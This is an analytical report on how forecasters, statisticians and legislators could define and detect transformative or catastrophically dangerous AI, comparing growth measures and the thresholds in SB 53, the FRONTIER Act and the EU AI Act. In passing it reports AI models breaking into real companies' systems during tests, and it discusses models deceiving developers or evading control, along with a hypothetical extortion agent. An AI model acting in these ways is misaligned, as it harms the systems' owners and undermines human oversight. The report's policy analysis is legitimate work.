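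Growiec and Prettner find that people should be willing to pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and sometimes shouldn't develop such AI at all. This result depends on there being a limit to how much extra wealth can improve the lives of people who are already rich. Suppose the present future is worth 100 points, a future of AI-driven abundance is worth 120 and extinction is worth nothing. Developing AI is then worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below one in six. If abundance were worth 1,000 points, a risk of almost 90% would be acceptable. A joint forecast can show the chances of each outcome, but people still have to decide how to value those outcomes.

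In February 2025, Metaculus users estimated on average a 9% chance that humanity would die out or almost die out by 2100, with AI responsible for about 8 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner note a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because users who wrongly predict survival lose points only if nobody is left to care about their scores. Forecasts of growth don't have this problem, so the two kinds of forecast may not be equally reliable even when they come from the same website.

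### Disagreements that remain

Some of the most striking disagreements arise because forecasters are predicting different things. Hassabis could be right to expect AGI by 2029 and an economist could be right to expect 2.5% growth until 2030, because companies might take years to adopt the technology. Likewise, forecasters wouldn't contradict themselves if they estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion and a 3% chance of extinction.

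Erdil's forecasts show how much one person's answers can depend on the question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. With Besiroglu, he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace workers. Quoted alone, the first figure would make him sound like a sceptic and the last like an enthusiast.

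Kokotajlo answered the same question about an intelligence explosion before 2029 with a probability of more than 50%. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because someone who starts at 20% would reach 50% after seeing evidence that is four times as likely in a world where the explosion is coming as in one where it isn't. The two agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan.

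Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI's abilities with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. This record is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' 12.6% chance of the rapid scenario. It is a much weaker reason to doubt their forecast of 4% growth if that scenario happens, because that forecast also depends on how companies use AI.

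The remaining disagreement about growth may be the hardest to settle. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting beliefs. Many economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues pointed to past growth rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies. Someone who starts from the recent growth in AI's abilities will find a break with the past much easier to imagine. Both starting points are reasonable, and another high benchmark score won't show which is better.

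If AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030, the growth that follows will be strong evidence about which forecasters understood its economic effects. Otherwise, forecasters will learn much less. When no scenario is assumed, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s is 2.5% among economists and 3% among AI specialists, a difference that an ordinary recession could hide.

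## How would anyone know that the line had been crossed?

Revisions to growth figures can erase even differences of several percentage points. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI was already raising American productivity, citing among his evidence output growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Fox Business' *US economy grew at 0.5% in fourth quarter* reported that the official figure for that quarter began at 1.4%, then fell to 0.7% and 0.5%. By October 2026 it was 0.2%, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026).

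These are all annual rates, so 3.7% means output rose by about 0.9% during the quarter, and 0.2% means it hardly rose. If hours worked stayed the same, the difference would take almost 0.9 points off productivity growth for the year. That is more than the rise in American productivity growth that EIG examined, from 1.5% to 2.2%. AI may still have helped, but much of this evidence that it did is gone.

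### Growth figures that change

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of growth about 30 days after a quarter ends, before it has much of the underlying data. It publishes a second estimate after 60 days and a third after 90, then revises the figures every autumn and more thoroughly about every five years. Between 2000 and 2024, the growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points from the first estimate to the third, although the revisions have become smaller (BEA, 2026). Estimates can also be late. A government shutdown delayed the first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 by three weeks, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026).

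A half-point revision makes almost no difference to a test of 20% or 30% growth, but it can decide a test set near ordinary growth. Someone who bet that US growth would exceed 4% in the third quarter of 2026 would have lost on 29 October, when the first estimate was 3.4%, but won in November, when BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%.

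### What GDP leaves out

GDP values most things at the price people pay, so it can miss a service that becomes free. If a chatbot prepares a tax return that an accountant used to prepare for $200, the household saves $200 but measured output may fall.

In *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, economists at BEA and the Philadelphia Fed estimate how much free content of all kinds would add to growth if the national accounts treated it as barter. They find that it would have added 0.09 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2022, and 0.22 points a year between 2022 and 2025. They think AI probably explains the increase. This correction would turn 2.5% growth into about 2.7%, so leaving out free content could not be hiding a transformation on Cotra's scale.

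Another approach is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered American adults payments to go without chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the average user wanted $124.50. Multiplying that by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year in *consumer surplus*, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July at $183 billion, or about 0.6% of US output.

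The median user wanted only $11.40, so a small group accounts for most of the total. GDP also leaves out the consumer surplus from coffee, refrigerators and everything else, so adding it for AI alone would overstate AI's importance.

Falling prices cause a different problem, because spending then understates the growth in AI output. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. After adjusting for quality, they find that AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year.

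National accounts show little of this, partly because companies use most AI output to make other things, and statisticians subtract such inputs to avoid counting them twice. The 2,000% figure also depends on how much economic value comes from better benchmark scores, which Korinek and McKelvey say is uncertain. If the test for transformative AI were 30% growth in AI's own output, AI would have passed it in 2024, although most of the economy had changed little.

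### Spending on AI and gains from AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies spend money building it, and people produce more by using it. A definition of transformative AI should mainly concern the second, because the effect of the spending fades when the spending stops.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much spending on data centres and their equipment has raised output. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that 75% of the excess went on imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from abroad, investment rises by $30,000 and the accounts subtract $30,000 for the import, so GDP doesn't change. The remaining 25% is about 0.3% of GDP, which is also the model's estimate of the increase in output.

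The effect is about 0.6% when it includes the rise in share prices that came with the construction boom. If the boom ended and those gains vanished, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

Neither estimate includes any gains from using AI. Furman thinks these gains have begun to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The 0.3% therefore does not measure how useful AI is, and would be the same if every new data centre were unused.

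A year earlier, Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. That figure is a share of the growth that happened, whereas the 2026 model estimates what would have happened without the boom. Furman warned at the time that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

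The gains from using AI are harder to find because the national accounts have no line for AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the category for computers includes ordinary office machines, and that Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. If a law firm uses AI to work faster, the gain may appear as higher output in whichever industry hired the firm.

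Researchers can instead compare industries. Suppose productivity grows 3 points faster than before in industries that use a lot of AI, and 1 point faster in those that use little. The extra 2 points might be due to AI, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* used this kind of comparison and found that AI was associated with higher productivity and less use of labour. The results were less robust when the paper assumed a different date for when AI became widespread.

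Most of the recent rise in US productivity growth began before generative AI spread, according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting AI with it. In July, Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. The economist Ilian Mihov saw no AI miracle in the productivity figures and calculated that total factor productivity was falling in 2026, according to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. If specialists can't agree on whether the effect is half a point or zero, a definition that requires proof of AI's contribution will be very hard to apply to small changes.

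### What happened to the call centres?

Call centres should be a good place to look for AI's effect on jobs, because chatbots can do much of the work. Their worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier.

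The decline coincided with the rise of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Revelio Labs has somewhat better evidence from middle-income countries, where call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office employment. After ChatGPT's launch, it stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. A general slump can't explain that, but a change specific to customer service could, such as customers switching to apps and websites.

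Contact centres and related businesses in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that the economist Torsten Slok thinks AI is the reason, because it makes each call cheaper and companies respond by buying more. JC Punongbayan is more cautious in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Hiring might have been even stronger without AI, and American proposals to discourage offshoring could reduce recruitment for reasons unrelated to AI.

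Both trends could be effects of AI. Suppose a company has 1,000 people answering 100,000 calls a month, and AI takes over 40% of all calls. If cheaper service raises the number of calls to 150,000, the company needs 900 people, but if it raises the number to 180,000, the company needs 1,080. AI does the same share of the work in both cases, so a definition based on tasks would treat them alike, while one based on jobs would not.

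### Harm that hasn't happened

An explosion that kills 60 people is much easier to notice than a change in productivity. But most years will pass without any severe harm, even if AI is dangerous.

If AI has a 10% chance of causing a severe incident each year, there is still a 73% chance that three years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is only 1%, that figure rises to 97%. Someone who began by thinking these two levels of risk equally likely should, after three years without an incident, raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 57%. At a 10% yearly risk, it would take 29 years for the chance of having had no incident to fall below 5%. By then developers would have replaced their models many times, and the safety of the old ones would be poor evidence about the new ones.

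This is why companies test for dangerous abilities instead of waiting for the event. The tests give results sooner, but they don't directly measure whether a model could cause the event. METR cites a 2024 result from OpenAI in which evaluators preferred AI-written instructions for chemical and biological weapons to expert-written ones 72% of the time. That score is worrying, but it can't show whether a reader could obtain the materials or get the experiments to work. Under a definition based on potential harm, people will usually have to decide from evidence like this whether a model has crossed the line.

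### Who caused it?

If a severe incident happens, investigators still have to decide whether it was due to AI. Suppose an attacker uses an AI agent to get into a hospital's computers through a flaw the hospital had neglected to fix, and patients die. They would have lived if any one of the attacker, the agent or the flaw had been absent, so it makes little sense to divide the deaths among these causes in shares that add up to 100%.

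A more useful question is whether the attack would have succeeded without the model. If *p₀* is the chance of success without it and *p₁* the chance with it, and the model never makes an attack fail that would otherwise have worked, then after a successful attack

chance that the model made the difference = (*p₁* − *p₀*) ÷ *p₁*.

In the earlier example of a biological attack, a model raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. If the attack succeeded, there would be a 90% chance that the model had made the difference. That chance falls to 20% if the attackers could have used a rival's free model and succeeded 0.8% of the time. Investigators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about two attacks with the same death toll and the same help from the model, depending on what else the attackers could have used.

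### What incident records can show

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen. The disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google showed that an AI model would break into a real company's systems during a test, which people could still dispute before 2026.

Incident records are much worse at showing how often incidents happen. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so they are more likely to include a chatbot's public blunder than an intrusion a company keeps quiet. Even developers can miss incidents in their own records. One of the four Claude intrusions took place in January, and Anthropic disclosed it more than six months later, a longer delay than for GDP figures.

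A rising count can also mean that people are reporting more. If victims report 20 of the 100 incidents that happen each year, and a new law or a frightening news story then leads them to report 60, the count triples although nothing has become more dangerous. The jump in Japanese breach reports in October 2026 was probably too large and sudden for increased reporting to be the whole explanation, but the reports don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

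To turn a count of incidents into a rate, investigators also need to know how many chances there were for an incident to happen. The number of transcripts that Anthropic searched doesn't measure this, because a model could not have broken into another company's computers in a conversation where it had no way to reach them.

### Earlier signs

Since growth figures and disasters both come late, people have looked for earlier signs. One is the market value of leading AI projects, which Kokotajlo considers a better guide than GDP. Furman calculates that seven companies that benefit from the construction boom account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. But share prices also respond to many other things. On 23 July 2026, the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in value as investors worried about their spending,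 according to 冯.

Revenue is a steadier measure because customers have paid for something, but it is a poor guide to danger. The hypothetical virus-laboratory model was dangerous, yet it earned only $20 million a year.

The share of tasks that AI has automated would be closer to what Karnofsky and Davidson meant, but nobody measures it directly. The nearest substitutes are surveys of adoption, whose results can differ depending on whether they count firms or people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't, only 10% of firms use it, but that 10% employs 91% of the workers. Neither survey measures how much of anyone's work AI does.

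Soto and colleagues also suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in industries exposed to AI than in other industries, which serve as a comparison. So far the gap between them has been fairly steady. Employment among young workers may provide an earlier sign. A Stanford study described in The Straits Times found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had lagged in exposed occupations, mainly because of weaker hiring, though the researchers did not claim that AI was the cause.

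Faster AI research could be an early sign of both growth and harm. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI agents complete half the time. Soto and colleagues note that by mid-2026 this length was doubling every several months. The measure covers the kind of work that AI companies are automating first, but it doesn't show whether AI is cheap enough to be worth using there.

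METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, which is a more direct sign of acceleration. But METR guessed AI's share of that acceleration, and neither measurement shows when faster research will affect the economy.

For harm, the closest equivalent is a *near miss*, an event that could have been severe but wasn't. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. If one intrusion in 200 led to a severe incident, 40 intrusions a year would mean an 18% chance of at least one severe incident that year. If better defences cut the rate to one in 2,000, the risk would be about the same with 400 intrusions a year. Investigators therefore need to know both how many intrusions there were and what stopped each one from doing more damage.

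### A growth question

Forecasters deal with these problems by writing *resolution criteria*, the rules for what observation will settle a question. A question about transformative AI might ask: "Before the end of 2045, will gross world product grow by an average of at least 20% a year over four consecutive years?" It could have these rules:

- The judge uses the World Bank's figures for world GDP after inflation, or the International Monetary Fund's if the World Bank has stopped publishing them. If neither publishes figures, the question is void.
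- Output in the fourth year must be at least 2.07 times the highest level in any year before the four began.
- The judge uses the figures available 18 months after the fourth year ends, and ignores later revisions.
- Nobody has to show that AI caused the growth.

The second rule stops a recovery like Macao's from counting. The last rule, which doesn't require proof that AI caused the growth, would be a mistake if the threshold were 4%, because the world could reach that for many reasons. But if growth stayed at 20% for four years, AI would be by far the most likely cause, and requiring proof would create disputes without adding much information.

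Suppose output grows by 30% a year for three years and then falls by 5%. It ends at 2.09 times its starting level, an average growth rate of 20.2% a year, so the answer is yes. If the World Bank then lowers its figure for the final year by 1%, the average becomes 19.9%, but the answer changes to no only if the revision comes within 18 months. This cutoff is arbitrary, but forecasters would know it in advance. They might object more to counting a boom that had already ended. Requiring output to grow by at least 10% in each of the four years would exclude it.

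### A harm question

A question about dangerous AI might ask: "Before the end of 2030, will an incident kill more than 50 people who would have lived if nobody involved had used generative AI?" It needs more rules about judgement:

- The deaths must result from one attack or malfunction, or from a connected series within 30 days, and must occur within a year of its start.
- An attacker's intentions or a victim's poor security do not rule an incident out.
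- Five judges, including specialists in that kind of incident, examine the evidence and publish their reasons. They ask the developer for its records of what the model did.
- The answer is yes if at least three judges think the whole statement is more likely true than false. If they can't get enough evidence within two years, the question is void.

Suppose attackers use an AI agent to shut down the computers of a group of hospitals for nine days. About 600 patients would normally have died in that time, but 670 did. The normal number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √600, or 24. The best estimate is therefore 70 extra deaths, and there is about a 79% chance that the attack killed more than 50 people.

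The judges also estimate that the attackers had an 80% chance of getting in with AI and would have had a 30% chance without it. The formula above then gives a 62.5% chance that AI made the difference. Each part of the statement is more likely true than false. But if the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.79 × 0.625, or just over 49%, so the answer is no. If the judges had voted on each part separately, they would have answered yes.

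## How do laws turn potential harm into a threshold?

Judges can argue about causes after people have died, but legislators want developers to take precautions before that. They need a rule that a company can apply to a model that hasn't hurt anyone. Such a rule has three parts:

- the harm that legislators want to prevent
- the models and companies that the rule covers
- the event that creates a duty, such as the release of a new model.

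News reports often mention only the harm, which can be misleading. A company may have to publish a safety plan even though nobody has died. Another company's model could kill 500 people without triggering any duty, because the rule doesn't cover models of its size.

### California's definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident", as the National Law Review summarises it. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

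- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law specifies how bad the incident must be, but not how likely it must be. If a company thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that its model will help someone kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A lawyer could argue that this risk is "material" or that it isn't.

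SB 53 covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, which the law defines by revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. It must also tell the state about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

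None of this specifies how capable a model has to be before it needs extra safeguards. Each company sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must describe them in its framework. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage such risks. Two companies could both comply even if one set its threshold at helping an amateur make a known pathogen and the other at helping an expert design a new one.

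The law therefore defines the disaster but lets companies choose which test score should cause concern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and because officials can hold a company to a promise it has published. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such safety frameworks. The weakness is that a company can make an undemanding promise and keep it. California may be moving towards firmer rules. In November, its governor announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

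New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in March 2026 lowered this to 50, the same as California's, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states still impose quite different duties, as New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which is also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

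### One incident or many?

The words "single incident" may exclude more harm than the figure of 50 deaths does. If a model contributes to incidents that cause damage *D₁*, *D₂* and so on, a law with these words compares the threshold with the largest of them:

max(*D₁*, *D₂*, …) > $1 billion.

Without them, a regulator could compare the threshold with the total:

*D₁* + *D₂* + … > $1 billion.

Road traffic shows how much the two tests can differ. Crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, or about 110 a day, but hardly any single crash kills more than 50. American roads would therefore almost never cause a catastrophe if each crash were counted separately, but would cause one every day if each day's deaths were added together.

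Almost any popular product would eventually fail the second test. If 20 million people use a chatbot and its mistakes cost them an average of $10 each per year, the total passes $1 billion after five years. Legislators could set a time limit, but then they would have to explain why $900 million in a year is tolerable and $1.1 billion is a catastrophe.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, left out the "single incident" requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The bill that grew out of the draft restored the requirement a month later.

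### The FRONTIER Act, read closely

That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but changes some of the wording around them, which makes it broader in one respect. California's list includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The federal bill adds "cyber" to the list of weapons, so it also covers a model that helps a hacker build a cyberweapon, if that help "is not publicly available".

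The condition on weapons help doesn't rule out other AI models as sources, so a developer could argue that its model's help was "publicly available" because a rival's free model offered the same thing. Another part of the definition, which excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere, sensibly doesn't count other general-purpose AI models as sources.

The bill defines property to include intangible property, such as data, but not "the loss of value of equity". If an attack destroys data worth $400 million and the victim's shares lose $3 billion in value, only the $400 million counts. This is a good rule because part of the fall in the share price reflects the same lost data, and the rest may reflect only investors' anxiety.

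Safeguards meet the definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Government-licensed outside organisations would use this standard to assess the largest developers.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a model will help cause a pandemic that kills a million people, and officials value each life at $10 million. The expected loss is

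0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion a year.

The same safeguards against the same danger are acceptable if the model brings $30 billion a year in benefits, but not if it brings $5 billion. A law about harm therefore depends partly on an economic quantity, which favours the most profitable models.

The definition also compares only totals, so developers can leave cheap improvements undone. Suppose the $30 billion model's developer could halve the risk by spending another $50 million a year. That would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, a hundred times the cost. Because the model already passes, the definition gives the developer no reason to spend the money. A better standard would require each safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs.

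The bill also defines incidents differently from the state laws. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The June federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill doesn't require injury for theft or loss of control either, and it again includes deception. If a thief copied a dangerous model but hadn't used it yet, that would be an incident under the July bill but probably not in California. The July bill is better here, since the developer may never get every copy back.

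None of the four Claude intrusions disclosed in 2026 is known to have injured anyone, so they probably wouldn't qualify as a loss of control under California law. Under the July bill, that would depend on whether a model is out of control when it follows its instructions but attacks the wrong computer. The bill's definitions don't explain the term.

### Three bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that Congress had by December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a bipartisan discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in which event triggers a duty.

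| Law or bill | Event | What has to follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | A large developer releases a new frontier model | The developer publishes a report on it |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A developer grows past the bill's size limits | It publishes a framework and pays for a yearly audit |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The government has to approve it first |
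| SAFE AI Act draft | A developer wants to release a model or use it internally | Government evaluators test it, and it must meet federal safety standards |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Training passes 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will | The developer tells the European Commission within two weeks, then assesses and reduces the risks |

A legal duty that begins when a model is released can come too late. The 2026 intrusions happened during tests, and a company can use a model to write code or do research for months before selling access to it. Of the three December proposals, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act draft as having models tested before internal use.

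The draft also has a trigger that doesn't require anyone to predict a particular disaster. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which could include harms much too small to meet the 50-death test.

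Most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

A federal definition also matters more if it replaces the states' definitions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the July bill, that bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. None of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a gap in the federal definition would do less damage.

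### Systemic risk in the European Union

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model. This main definition does not set a minimum number of deaths.

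The EU definition is much broader than the American ones. It has no list of weapons and crimes, and it can include a large number of small harms. Its reference to a model's reach also adds something close to an economic test. One factor the Commission can consider is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which measures popularity much more than danger.

The act makes this vague definition workable by presuming that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

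The American laws instead include a threshold of 10^26 operations in their definition of a frontier model, and they define catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore can't pose a "catastrophic risk" under California's law, even if it helps someone kill a thousand people.

### What the Claude figures mean for 10^26

This makes the training figures for Anthropic's models legally important. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That number includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The FRONTIER Act also counts both stages, so most of these models would be under its limit, and a developer can't stay under it by moving work from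 the first stage to the second.

The law still applies to Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the limit. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If any of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a framework, but the framework doesn't have to cover its smaller models. A company whose models were all under the limit would have no duties under the law.

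Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic has proposed, would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. The lower threshold would cover it for about two more years.

Someone therefore needs the power to lower a fixed threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires officials to set the threshold so that it includes the models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But it allows them only to raise the threshold, even though improved algorithms would call for lowering it. This looks like a holdover from when legislators worried mainly that ordinary companies would soon be training models above 10^26.

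An alternative is to measure the model instead of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But loss can miss as much as compute does. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3, according to Radar Digital. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

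Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. These tests measure danger much more directly than compute does, but a company gets the results only after it has paid for training. That timing conflicts with California's criteria for a definition. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state must consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules when it reviews its own. The section also favours definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. Compute does well on all of these criteria, and its main weakness is in identifying dangerous models.

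A compute threshold is probably most useful for deciding which models to test. If a test finds nothing dangerous, the company has lost only the cost of testing. The threshold of 10^26 operations is already out of date as a permanent exemption for all models below it.

### Three invented cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular events. In each case, a large developer's model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, which is enough to meet any compute threshold in the definitions.

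In a hypothetical cyberattack, a gang tells an AI agent to extort money from a cloud-storage company, then leaves it to work alone. Over one weekend, the agent breaks in and destroys files and equipment worth $1.8 billion. Nobody is hurt. The attack still meets the threshold in California and under the July bill, because it is a single incident in which a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight causes more than $1 billion in damage.

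Small changes in the facts can change whether a law covers the attack. If a hacker approves every step, the attack probably no longer meets California's definition, though the federal bill may still cover it as help with a cyber weapon. If $900 million of the loss is sales that the company's customers missed, the remaining property damage is only $900 million, and a court would have to decide whether missed sales count as property damage too.

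Suppose a thousand unconnected criminals use the model to imitate company executives' voices. Each persuades one finance department to transfer $1.5 million, so the victims lose $1.5 billion in total. Each fraud is less than one six-hundredth of the threshold, so there is no catastrophic risk under either American definition. The total would have met the dollar figure in the June draft. But if that draft also required theft without human oversight, as the July bill does, the frauds might still not have qualified, because a person directed each one.

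If one agent instead commits all thousand frauds in a week after a single instruction, a prosecutor could reasonably call that one incident. The victims have lost the same amount as before, but the law may treat the loss as a catastrophe because one criminal was responsible instead of a thousand. The July bill doesn't define "incident", so a court might have to decide.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that manages a country's card-payment network makes a faulty change that stops payments for a week. Shops lose $4 billion in sales and make up $3 billion of it over the next month. Engineers restore every account, and nobody is hurt. The American definitions exclude this case regardless of the damage, because the faulty change didn't involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control.

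The EU's definition of systemic risk could include such an outage because of its effect on society. However, the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible". The developer might therefore have to reduce the risk of the outage, even though the outage itself might not count as a serious incident unless it also seriously harmed people, property or the environment.

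The American definitions have no such condition. If an unsupervised agent had deliberately attacked the network and destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment, the incident would count even if insurers covered the full loss and the economy recovered within a month.

| Case | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version | EU systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack by an unsupervised agent | Yes | Yes | Probably |
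| The same attack, with a hacker approving each step | Probably not | Probably, if the help wasn't available elsewhere | Probably |
| A thousand frauds by separate criminals | No | No | Possibly |
| A thousand frauds by one unsupervised agent | Arguable | Arguable | Possibly |
| Week-long outage caused by a mistake | No | No | Possibly |

The last column has "possibly" entries because the EU defines systemic risk broadly. A company can read the definition carefully and still not know whether the risk of a thousand frauds is systemic.

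### How narrow should the definition be?

The best argument for a narrow definition is that companies can be certain whether the law covers them. A developer can estimate its training compute and look up its revenue in an afternoon, and most companies that use AI will learn that the law doesn't apply to them. If a broad law covered 20,000 companies and cost each of them $100,000 a year, the total would be $2 billion a year, twice the damage from an incident that just meets the threshold. A narrow law that cost ten developers $5 million each would cost $50 million in total.

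Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a version of this argument. It argues that SB 53 is a better first step than SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It adds that SB 53's value will depend on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. The Claude figures make that condition look more important.

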